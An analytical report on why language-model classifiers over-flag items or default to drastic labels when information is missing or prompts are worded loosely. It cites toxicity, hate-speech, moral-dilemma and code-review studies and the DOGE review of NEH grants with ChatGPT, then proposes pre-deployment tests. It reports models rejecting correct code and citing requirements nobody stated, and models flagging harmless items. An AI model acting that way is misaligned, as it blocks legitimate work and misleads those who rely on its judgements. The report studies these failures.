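They tested the idea by adding an introduction to 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98 per cent of them when the introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented", and 2.14 per cent when it mentioned politics and a Republican. The same change raised Llama-3.1 8B's rate from 5.56 to 6.62 per cent. These increases are small in absolute terms, but they show that the assumed setting can affect the label. When the setting is missing, a model that assumes a suspicious one will flag more than a model that assumes an innocent one. The VA model assumed administrative work when it lacked information.

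### Hate speech, and one topic in particular

In the third area, over-flagging depended heavily on the question and the topic. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had models label 25,974 German TikTok comments on immigration as hostile to immigrants or not. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2 per cent hostile when asked a single question. When the researchers asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively, the figure fell to 21.8 per cent. Human annotators labelled 21.7 per cent of a smaller set hostile.

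The match with the human figure is misleadingly close because the researchers deliberately added extra comments to the human sample that GPT-5.2 had flagged under the single question. People would probably label less than 21.7 per cent of the full collection hostile. Annotators confirmed 61 per cent of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged with two questions and 49 per cent of those it flagged with one, so splitting the question helped a good deal, but GPT-5.2 still flagged too many comments. The split also didn't bring every model to the same threshold, since Qwen3.5-122B labelled 30.6 per cent hostile with the same two questions.

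Sorting the comments into 22 topics shows where the excess occurred. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.7 percentage points above the human rate with one question and 0.7 points above it with two. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the single question let the model flag any comment that combined immigration vocabulary with a negative tone. With two questions, the model had to judge separately whom the negativity was aimed at.

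This remedy did not work for comments about border control. Every combination of model and prompt flagged them 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. A general tendency to choose the severe label would have raised the rates across most topics, so this pattern looks more like a mistaken association with certain words. Because the topic was so small, it barely affected the overall results, and an overall false-positive rate would not have revealed the problem.

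### Dilemmas in which models prefer to do nothing

When researchers ask models whether to act, they mostly find a preference for inaction, which is evidence against a general preference for drastic action. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning a preference for harm from doing nothing over comparable harm from acting. Some of the dilemmas came from psychology experiments. Others, as 404 Media reported, imitated posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

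Cheung and colleagues found a second bias, towards answering "no". A model with this bias may advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, their preprint, reports this bias in every model tested except GPT-4o. Dolan (2025) noted in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people did not show it.

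Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, extended the work to 218 dilemmas and 13 models. Each dilemma has two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that favours killing the deer should answer "yes" and then "no", and one that doesn't should answer "no" and then "yes". Two "no" answers count as omission bias, because the model chose inaction both times even though the outcomes differed. Two "yes" answers count as action bias.

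| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction, while Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o leaned towards action. Most answers were consistent across the two versions. The rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which five simulated moral philosophers disagreed. For the eight models in the main study, omission bias averaged about 17 per cent in a random sample of the dilemmas before this selection, compared with 30 per cent in the selected set.

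A more serious problem is that "no" always meant inaction, so a model that simply preferred the word "no" would get a perfect score for omission bias even if it had no bias against acting. GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias in the earlier study and also had the lowest rate of omission bias here, which fits this explanation. One model is weak evidence, but a study would need to separate the two biases to show how much of the effect is a bias against acting.

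In the main test, the models had to reply with only "yes" or "no". When Lee and colleagues told the eight main models to think step by step first, the average rate of omission bias fell from 30.0 to 14.0 per cent and action bias rose from 6.2 to 14.3 per cent, so the average lean towards inaction disappeared. Asking a model to imagine the reversed situation before its final answer instead raised omission bias to 56.7 per cent.

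Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to smaller changes, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences did not hold up. If a model's preference changes with the options' names, it is closer to label bias than to a moral view.

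### None of these studies took information away

To support a claim about blank records, researchers would have to remove information from an item and check whether models choose the drastic label more often. None of the studies of over-flagging or omission bias did this.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Could the model abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| Al Haddad and colleagues | Style of prompt, type of organisation | Yes, by answering "Unknown" |
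| Wang and colleagues | Cut-off for a flag, topic mentioned before the comment | No |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One question or two, choice of model | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Which outcome followed from inaction, instructions for reasoning | No |

Some of these studies had missing information, but none varied how much was missing. Wang and colleagues showed models comments without the surrounding conversation, and never restored it to see whether the false positives went away. Hakimi and colleagues used TikTok comments that replied to videos neither the models nor the human annotators saw. The vulnerability prompts encouraged models to answer "Unknown" when information was insufficient, but the researchers did not delete facts to test whether models would do so.

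Patel and colleagues came nearest to testing this, though they added information instead of removing it. They gave the models three similar extracts from past logs, each with its correct label. The predictions became less lopsided, which is consistent with the odds formula if the stronger evidence outweighed the prior. However, the examples also showed the models which labels had been correct before, and this could have changed the prior itself.

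Models can avoid the suspicious answer when the task makes it clear that information is missing. Huang and colleagues also used questions about people from different social groups, in which the text leaves out who did what and the correct answer is "Cannot be determined". The three models chose that answer 83 to 91 per cent of the time. The questions come from a 2022 public test, so developers may well have trained models to handle them, and these results may not carry over to contracts.

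### Choosing a label and judging an act

Over-flagging and omission bias can exist in the same model because the two kinds of study test different tasks. When a model answers "Is this comment toxic?", it describes the comment, and someone else's rule determines that a comment described as toxic gets deleted. In the deer question, the model chooses between outcomes that the prompt spells out. A model might therefore call a comment toxic even if it would hesitate to delete it.

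The VA prompt falls between the two, because "munchable" describes a contract but the instructions also mentioned termination, the consequence of that label. A bias against acting could have made the model favour keeping the contract, while a tendency to associate the label too readily with administrative work could have made it favour cancelling. The published studies don't allow us to predict which effect would be stronger.

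The severe label can also be the cautious one. Marking a software flaw as urgent is cautious if the worst mistake is to leave it open to attackers, and a moderator who fears missing abuse will remove borderline comments. Over-flagging in those fields may reflect caution about false negatives. With a contract for ceiling lifts, caution could mean avoiding waste or protecting patients, and the prompt was mostly about waste.

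The effect of a lean towards "no" would depend on how the question was worded. A model with that lean would recommend keeping a blank contract if asked whether VA should cancel it, but would recommend ending the same contract if asked whether VA should keep it. Even a model with a real preference for inaction could let a service end, because many contracts run for a fixed term and lapse unless an official extends them.

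## How does the wording of the request change the answer?

In March 2025, while Lavingia was building the VA tool, two other members of DOGE were using ChatGPT to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). This federal agency funds research and public projects in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The NEH prompt was one short question with a few formatting rules. Unlike the VA prompt, which contained long lists of work to cancel or keep, it didn't mention cancelling anything. Even so, ChatGPT apparently gave most of the grants the answer that marked them for termination.

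### One question, 1,162 times

NEH's own staff reviewed the grants first. Executive orders had directed agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low by how much they promoted these things, or "N/A" if the reviewers saw no risk that they did.

The DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had never worked in government. They met the agency's leaders on March 12 and received the staff ratings the next day. Fox then used ChatGPT on the grants that staff had rated N/A. There were 1,162 of them, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit by scholarly societies.

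For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be factual, stay under 120 characters, and begin with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. It could not use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". ACLS (2026) published the full wording with an index of the court exhibits. Fox did not define DEI, and testified to not knowing how the model understood it. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

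McMahon (2026), the federal judge who decided the case, reproduced many of the answers in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Some of the grants had an obvious connection to race or sex. ChatGPT answered "yes" for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, on the grounds that the event had affected Black civil rights. For other grants, a single word seems to have been enough, such as a whaling museum's promise of an "inclusive" experience for visitors. In a few cases it is hard to find any connection. ChatGPT answered "yes" for an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because it would help people understand Roman history and law. It also answered "yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, with an explanation that only restated the project and added "#DEI".

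The plastics answer also broke two of the rules. It used the banned phrase "this description" and was about 175 characters long. Either ChatGPT followed the prompt loosely or Fox changed the wording partway through.

ChatGPT sometimes answered "no". It answered "no" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature, but "yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans. McMahon treated these two answers as evidence of racial discrimination.

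### What ChatGPT answered and what people decided

Fox combined ChatGPT's "yes" answers with the grants staff had flagged to produce a list of 1,057 grants marked as DEI. Readers can easily mistake this number for ChatGPT's own count. The table shows the steps separately, using figures from the plaintiffs' statement and from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

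| Group of grants | Who put them there | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rated N/A, then sent to ChatGPT | NEH staff, then Fox | 1,162 |
| Marked as DEI on the combined list | NEH staff or ChatGPT | 1,057 |
| Not marked as DEI, but reviewed for cancellation anyway | Fox and Cavanaugh | About 400 |
| Spared | Fox and Cavanaugh, after suggestions from NEH's leaders | About 40 |
| Terminated | Fox and Cavanaugh | 1,477 |

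These figures allow a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT's answer was "yes". If all 1,057 marked grants ended, another 420 ended without the mark. Adding the 40 spared grants gives about 460 unmarked grants. If all of these went through ChatGPT and received a "no", about 700 of the 1,162 received a "yes", or about 60 per cent. Using the filing's figure of about 400 unmarked grants instead gives about 760, or about 66 per cent.

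That is a high rate for grants that staff had already cleared. But staff had judged whether a grant *promoted* DEI, while ChatGPT had to say whether it *related at all* to DEI. A documentary about a massacre of Black Americans can easily relate to DEI without promoting it. The gap is in the direction we would expect from the difference in wording, but the comparison isn't a clean test because people made one set of judgements and a model made the other.

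Fox and Cavanaugh ended roughly nine in ten of the Biden-era grants for which ChatGPT had answered "no." Cavanaugh testified that these grants counted as wasteful unless they aligned with the new administration. The two kept mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. A better-worded request might therefore have changed the recorded reason for many terminations without saving many grants.

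Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, tried to save more grants. On April 1 he told Fox that the grants rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and recommended against cancelling those whose stated reason showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. When lawyers later showed him some of the reasons, he agreed that they did not justify ending the grants.

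### The ruling

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by discriminating against viewpoints. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, sex, religion and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end. DOGE also had no legal authority to end NEH grants. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices, but did not order it to pay the money immediately.

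The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the excuse of Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and Fox had copied the answers word for word into the lists of grants to terminate. Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not point to one case in which he had disagreed with an answer and spared the grant.

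This reasoning did not depend on the labels being wrong, so a more accurate model would not have fixed the legal problem. "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct," McMahon wrote, because any grant that received the label was marked for termination.

Just after the ruling, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to Collins's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026). By June 30, NEH had begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), which mentions no appeal.

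### Why "yes" was the easier answer

The wording of the question is a simpler explanation for ChatGPT's answers than the one McMahon suggested. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to terminate, and supplied them. Fox did testify that the purpose was "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, but the prompt did not state that purpose. The repetition could have affected ChatGPT's answers only if Fox had put many descriptions into one conversation. ChatGPT also answered "no" some 400 times.

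With "at all" in the question, one connection is enough for a "yes". Suppose a description touches on ten themes, and the model has a 10 per cent chance of linking each one to DEI. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one link is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. In this invented example, a model that rarely links any one theme to DEI could still say "yes" to most grants. Humanities projects are also mostly about people and their cultures, so a model has many themes it could link to DEI.

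The request did not define DEI, which made this worse. DEI can mean an employer's hiring policy, a political outlook, or any subject involving a minority. If the model answered "yes" for any grant that fit one of these meanings, each extra meaning added "yes" answers.

The format didn't allow answers like "slightly" or "it depends what you mean by DEI". It also put the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless ChatGPT reasoned beforehand, it could only use the explanation to justify a choice it had already made.

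The NEH prompt placed the burden of proof on the opposite side from the VA prompt. The VA rule required evidence of patient care to keep a contract, so a blank record pointed towards cancellation. In the NEH prompt, the label that led to termination required evidence of a link to DEI. A model that treated everything unstated as false would have answered "no" to a blank description, and the grant would not have been labeled. Too many grants were flagged under the NEH prompt because almost any evidence was enough.

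### Which to cancel, or which to keep

People don't always choose consistently when asked which items to cancel and which to keep, even though each answer implies the other. Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus Rejecting*, described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect. The other had strong advantages, including a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as frequent work travel. When Shafir asked people which parent should get custody, 64 per cent picked the second. When he asked others which parent should be *denied* custody, 55 per cent picked the second. These figures would add up to 100 per cent if people treated the two questions as equivalent.

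Shafir proposed that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject. The second parent offered more of both. However, the effect may not be robust. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the custody question with thousands of people and did not reproduce the effect.

If a language model behaved as Shafir proposed, the wording would matter a great deal for records that contain little information. When asked which contracts to cancel, the model would look for reasons to cancel, find few in such a record, and keep the contract. If it were instead asked which contracts to keep, it would look for reasons to keep and find few of them, so it would cancel the same contract. The VA prompt nominally asked which contracts to cancel, but its requirement for evidence of patient care made the task more like choosing which ones to keep.

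Lee and colleagues' paired moral dilemmas show that reversing a question can change which outcome a language model favours. But they don't show whether models look for different reasons when asked whether to keep something than when asked whether to cancel it.

### Asking for a fault

A question can also presuppose what it is meant to find out. "What is wasteful about this contract?" presupposes that something is wasteful. In *Eyewitness Testimony*, Loftus and Zanni (1975) showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them whether they had seen "a broken headlight" and others whether they had seen "the broken headlight". People asked the second version were more likely to report things that were not in the film and less likely to answer "I don't know". The same effect in a classifier would mean more false positives and fewer abstentions.

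The closest test with language models comes from computer programming. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a piece of code, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models could not run the code. The study used more than 700 tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct version and a buggy one, so the researchers could count how often the models rejected correct code and how often they accepted buggy code.

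Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The shortest asked only for a verdict of "yes" or "no". Another also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and then, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected version of the code. The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected, in the order HumanEval / MBPP / QuixBugs.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
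|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 35.9 / 35.0 | 58.5 / 74.1 / 45.0 | 73.2 / 87.9 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 34.7 / 25.0 | 23.2 / 35.1 / 22.5 | 34.1 / 39.6 / 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 58.5 / 40.0 | 34.1 / 55.7 / 40.0 | 36.0 / 62.3 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 74.7 / 52.5 | 86.6 / 91.9 / 87.5 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 60.9 / 40.0 | 31.1 / 47.8 / 32.5 | 48.8 / 74.3 / 62.5 |

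Every model rejected correct code more often with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on all three collections. GPT-4o changed most, from rejecting about a quarter of the correct HumanEval programs to rejecting nearly three quarters.

In their abstract, Jin and Chen attribute the rise to more detailed prompts, particularly those that require explanations and corrections. Their table supports this for the longest prompt, but not for explanations alone. Asking for an explanation raised the rejection rate in eight of the 15 combinations of model and collection, lowered it in six, including all three for Mistral, and left one unchanged. So the NEH prompt's request for a brief explanation was not necessarily what made ChatGPT more likely to answer "yes".

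The request for a repair may matter because it suggests there is something to repair. In the longest prompt, two of the three steps were about what to do with faulty code, and nothing after the verdict mentioned correct code. This suggestion is weaker than assuming a fault outright, since the model could still answer "yes" and stop. The experiment can't separate the effect of asking for a repair from the effect of asking for explanations only when the answer is "no".

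Extra reasoning is a less likely cause. The longer prompts asked for the verdict first, as the NEH prompt did. If the models kept to that order, they gave the verdict before writing the explanation or the repair, so merely being asked for them must have changed the verdict.

Stricter prompts also caught more bugs, so the added strictness could have been worthwhile. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted four of the 164 buggy HumanEval programs. With the longest, it accepted none, but it rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43. It rejected 77 more correct programs to catch four more buggy ones. If correct and buggy programs are equally common, that is worthwhile only if missing a bug is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct program. If most programs are correct, missing a bug would have to be even worse than that to justify the stricter prompt.

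In a signal detection analysis that counts a rejection as a flag, Gemini's discrimination (*d′*) on HumanEval was about 2.0 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, so it was no better at telling good code from bad with the longest one. Its bar (*c*) fell from −0.36 with the shortest prompt to −0.60 with the longest, so it needed less evidence to reject a program.

Jin and Chen also sorted the 4,190 reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48.2 per cent were alleged flaws in the logic, often given without an example that would show the flaw. Another 14.1 per cent were alleged breaches of requirements that nobody had stated. The VA model similarly filled in a purpose for the ceiling-lift contract and then judged the contract by it.

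Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because the MBPP requirements are often only a sentence long and a careful reviewer could object that they leave something open. That might be why most models rejected more correct code from MBPP than from the other collections. Short requirements don't explain the difference between prompts, though, because every prompt used the same requirements. All five models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

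### Stated goals, named actions and forced answers

A prompt can also tell the model to favour one answer. The VA prompt, for example, included an instruction to "be more aggressive about termination" for some contracts. Nobody has published a comparison of that prompt with and without the line. But in Min and colleagues' study, telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt led to fewer unsupported "no" answers and more needless "unknown" ones. An instruction to favour cancellation could plausibly have a similar effect, leading the model to catch more wasteful contracts but also flag more needed ones.

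Telling a model a fact about the information may change its answer less than telling it which label to prefer. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues warned models about insufficient information, the answers hardly changed, but the questions were in fact complete.

The name of the label might matter as well. Fox asked only whether each grant "relates to DEI", which is a question about its subject, and the people using the answers decided what to do with the grants. Any tendency ChatGPT might have to avoid ending a scholar's funding therefore had no reason to affect its answers. Asking whether NEH should terminate each grant might have produced fewer "yes" answers, or more if the model treated the question as a sign that termination was expected.

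There is little evidence on this. When Belardinelli and colleagues replaced truth values with actions in ClosureBench, the larger models still held back too often, so naming an action does not seem to have made them reckless. But refusing to approve software is usually the cautious choice, unlike refusing to continue a grant.

Forced yes-or-no answers can hide a disagreement about what the question means. When Hakimi and colleagues split one question about hostile comments into two, GPT-5.2 labelled fewer of them hostile. Fox could have split the NEH question similarly, asking first whether a project concerned a particular group and then whether it advocated or ran a DEI programme. The Colfax documentary would probably have got a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second. Splitting the question would have made the labels more accurate, but selecting grants by viewpoint would still have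 been unlawful.

Letting a model reason before a forced answer can also change the answer, but doesn't always improve it. In Lee and colleagues' dilemmas, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias towards inaction but increased the bias towards action. If a prompt demands "yes" or "no" first, as Fox's did, a model without a separate reasoning stage can't work through the question before answering.

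### Wording and missing information together

None of these experiments varied both the termination framing and the missing information. Jin and Chen changed the request but always supplied the whole program. Min and colleagues varied the instructions and the coverage of the evidence, but their labels had no consequences. ClosureBench combined missing facts with named actions but did not compare a request to cancel with a request to keep. The claim that a prompt about cancellation makes a model more likely to cancel a blank contract is therefore an inference from separate findings.

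It is reasonable to infer that wording matters most when the record is blank, because there is no evidence to offset its effect. If a contract clearly pays for surgery, the classifier's answer should stay the same under most changes in phrasing, because the evidence is far from the decision threshold.

The size of the combined effect is harder to predict. When the longest prompt lowered Gemini's threshold, it wrongly flagged only 14 more of the 164 correct HumanEval programs, because programs differ in how suspicious they look. Blank records all look alike, so a change of wording will change nearly all of their labels if it moves the threshold past the point where they sit, and none if it doesn't. A department could therefore test a new prompt on complete contracts, see the number of flags rise by a few per cent, and still find that the same prompt flags every contract whose text failed to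 load.

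## Which tests would reveal the problem before deployment?

A classifier can score 95 per cent in testing and still flag every contract whose text is missing. Suppose a department tests one on 1,000 contracts, and it correctly labels the 950 whose records contain enough information to choose a label. The other 50 are undecidable, meaning that the text shown supports neither label. The classifier wrongly flags all 50 for cancellation, but its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent.

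Classifiers with very different strengths could get the same score. The last column assumes that each classifier performs as well as before on each kind of contract.

| Classifier | Right on the 950 decidable contracts | Abstained on the 50 undecidable ones | Accuracy | Accuracy if 300 in 1,000 were undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 95% | 70% |
| B | 900 | 50 | 95% | 96% |

If a new file format caused more documents to arrive blank, the department would discover the difference only after launch. Finding the missing documents and scoring the flags against them would not help much, because if five of the 50 contracts turned out to be wasteful, classifier A's accuracy would rise to 95.5 per cent through five lucky guesses. The test should report the results for undecidable items separately.

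In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues objected to relying on accuracy scores and published CheckList, a method for testing language software. It borrows behavioural testing from software engineering, where programmers give a program chosen inputs and check what it does. Some CheckList tests check a simple skill, such as recognising that "not good" is negative. Others change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one person's name for another, or in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Applied to the classifiers in this report, the three kinds of test would check that a classifier abstains on a blank record, makes the same recommendation when someone rewords the question, and moves towards abstention when someone deletes the decisive passage.

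### Building the sample

The people who label the test contracts should work from the original files, because text extraction can fail. Two people read each contract separately, choose "cancel", "keep" or "insufficient information", and mark the passage they based their choice on. Two others then label the same contract using only the text that the model will receive. If the full contract supports "keep" but the model receives only the first 10,000 characters, and these support neither "cancel" nor "keep", the classifier should answer "insufficient information".

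A random sample may contain too few undecidable contracts. If one contract in a hundred is undecidable, a sample of 300 will have about three. The department can add records on which extraction failed, and make more by deleting passages from complete contracts. Somebody who has not seen the original should check whether each edited version can still be decided, since many of Afrasyab's shortened medical messages turned out to be answerable. The sample should also include the complete versions, because otherwise a classifier that always abstained would get a perfect score.

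Adding undecidable items makes the sample unlike the real collection, so its overall error rate is a poor estimate of the rate in practice. The department should calculate an error rate for each kind of item and weight it by how common that kind is in the real collection. It should also leave part of the sample unused until the prompt is final, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to fix errors on one set of contracts will perform better on those contracts than on new ones.

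### Blank records

For this test, the department runs its exact deployment prompt on records with no usable content. Some should be empty. Others can contain only page numbers, garbled text from a bad scan, an error message, or a form with "Not found" in every field. A few unreadable files should also go through the whole system, because pasting an empty record into the prompt skips the extraction software.

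The testers count how many records receive each label. A single drastic label should stop the launch, because nothing in the record could justify it. If no label lets the model abstain, the test shows which label it defaults to, much as the empty input does in contextual calibration.

Passing is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

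(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Records tested, with no failures | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If a classifier has no failures on 60 blank records, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. At that rate, a department expecting 1,000 blank records would see about 50 of them flagged. If it would tolerate no more than ten, it needs to test about 300 blank records without a failure.

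The formula requires independent records drawn from the kinds that will turn up in practice. Sending the same empty prompt 60 times, with the model set to give its most probable answer, is closer to one trial than to 60. A set of 60 files that failed in different ways would be a better test.

A classifier can pass this test and still mishandle partial records, which earlier studies suggest are harder. A department could even pass it by adding code that keeps empty records from reaching the model, which would be a sensible precaution but would not prevent errors on a contract cut off halfway.

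### Removing the decisive passage

To test partial records, the department takes contracts that the classifier labels correctly and makes three altered versions of each. The first omits the passage that decided the label, the second omits an unrelated passage of about the same length, and the third is cut off at the system's character limit. The second version is a control, because labels sometimes change for trivial reasons.

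The main measure is the number of needed contracts that change from "keep" to "cancel" when the decisive passage is deleted. Suppose that, out of 100 needed contracts, the classifier recommends cancelling 12 only after the decisive passage is deleted and three only after the control deletion. If both deletions were equally likely to have this effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. That is a good reason to stop the launch. A smaller difference might not be, but the testers should choose the threshold before they see the results.

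The test should also include wasteful contracts. Once the evidence of waste is removed, the right answer is usually "insufficient information". If the classifier still recommends cancelling those contracts and starts to recommend cancelling needed ones, its default is probably cancellation.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used a related design with 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In one condition, a model received the evidence about a claim mixed with passages written for other claims. In the other, it received only passages written for other claims, chosen because they used similar words. The model could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

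| Model | Gave a verdict with the evidence | Gave a verdict without it | Right overall with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 186 of 300 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 156 of 300 |

Of the 43 verdicts, 27 matched the fact-checkers' conclusions, as did 17 of the 21, so these verdicts are not simply errors. Some of the other passages may have been relevant to the claim, and some answers may have been in the models' training data. A department needs to worry less about this with an obscure maintenance contract than with a famous public claim, though a model could base a guess on what it learned about a well-known vendor.

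The larger model withheld a verdict more often than the smaller one when the evidence was missing, which is safer, but it also did so far more often when it had the evidence, and it got fewer claims right. If giving a verdict is treated as signaling that the evidence is present, signal detection theory gives a discrimination (*d′*) of about 1.5 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. The larger model mainly had a higher threshold for giving a verdict, which testers would have missed if they had run only one of the two conditions. The prompt may have contributed, because Pavlíček and colleagues had developed it using the smaller model.

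They also measured how much answers vary when the evidence stays the same. They compared one reading of the evidence with a majority vote over five readings, each with the passages in a different order, and the answers for 8 per cent of the claims switched between right and wrong. A deletion test without a control could easily mistake variation of this size for an effect of the missing passage.

The deletion test covers only the passages that somebody recognised as decisive. It can also miss a gap that was in the document from the start. If no version of a contract mentions VA's staffing, for example, the test won't show that the model is guessing whether employees could do the work.

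### Reversing the question

The department can next ask about each record twice, keeping the criteria and contract text the same: once with "Should VA cancel this contract?" and once with "Should VA keep this contract?" For a blank record, the two answers help show whether the model tends to choose an outcome, such as cancellation, or a word, such as "yes."

| "Should VA cancel it?" | "Should VA keep it?" | What the pair suggests |
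|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The classifier defaults to cancelling |
| No | Yes | The classifier defaults to keeping |
| No | No | It leans towards "no" |
| Yes | Yes | It leans towards "yes" |
| Insufficient information | Insufficient information | Correct |

Testers should also change the order of the labels, in case the classifier favours whichever comes first. They should count how often the recommended outcome changes with the wording, separately for complete, partial and blank records. A few changes may be tolerable when the record is complete and the contract is borderline. Any recommendation to cancel based on a blank record should stop the launch, however the question was worded.

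A classifier can still give consistent answers that are wrong, for example by cancelling every blank contract under both wordings. Reversing the question also does not remove assumptions that both prompts share. If both describe office support as inessential, the classifier may recommend cancelling a contract that a hospital depends on, whichever wording is used.

### Adding a way to abstain

If a tool has only two substantive labels, testers can rerun the whole sample with "insufficient information" added as a third label and nothing else changed. They should count the abstentions on undecidable items, the abstentions on decidable items, and the undecidable items that still receive the drastic label.

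This comparison can also help identify the cause. If the original tool flags all 50 undecidable contracts and 48 of them move to the new label, the lack of an alternative probably caused most of the flags. If 48 remain flagged, the cause is more likely to be the rule in the prompt or the way the model handles missing evidence. Running the sample a third time without the rule would help distinguish between those two.

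If the classifier gives any undecidable contract the drastic label, the launch should wait until someone has explained why. The launch should also wait if the classifier abstains on too many complete contracts, since the staff who follow up on abstentions may stop looking carefully. Min and colleagues' over-closure and under-closure rates measure a similar pair of errors.

Even a good result may not apply to contracts cut off neatly at a page break, because the model may mistake them for complete ones.

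### Patterns in the flags

Some checks need no labelled sample. Before anybody acts on the results, the department can sort the contracts by how much text reached the model and compare the flag rates. This is an invented example:

| Text that reached the model | Contracts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 characters | 100 | 80% |
| 500 to 4,999 characters | 300 | 30% |
| 5,000 to 9,999 characters | 300 | 28% |
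| Cut off at 10,000 characters | 300 | 45% |

The high flag rate in the top row suggests that the tool is treating missing text as a reason to cancel, but very short contracts may really be less important. To find out, the testers could cut some long contracts to 500 characters and see whether their flag rate rises towards 80 per cent. The launch should wait until they have done that and read a sample of the contracts in the top row.

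Flag rates can also rise with length because some systems split a long document into segments and flag the whole document if any segment is flagged. If each segment independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false flag, a document with 14 segments has a 51 per cent chance of at least one. Blank records also won't stand out if the tool flags nearly everything.

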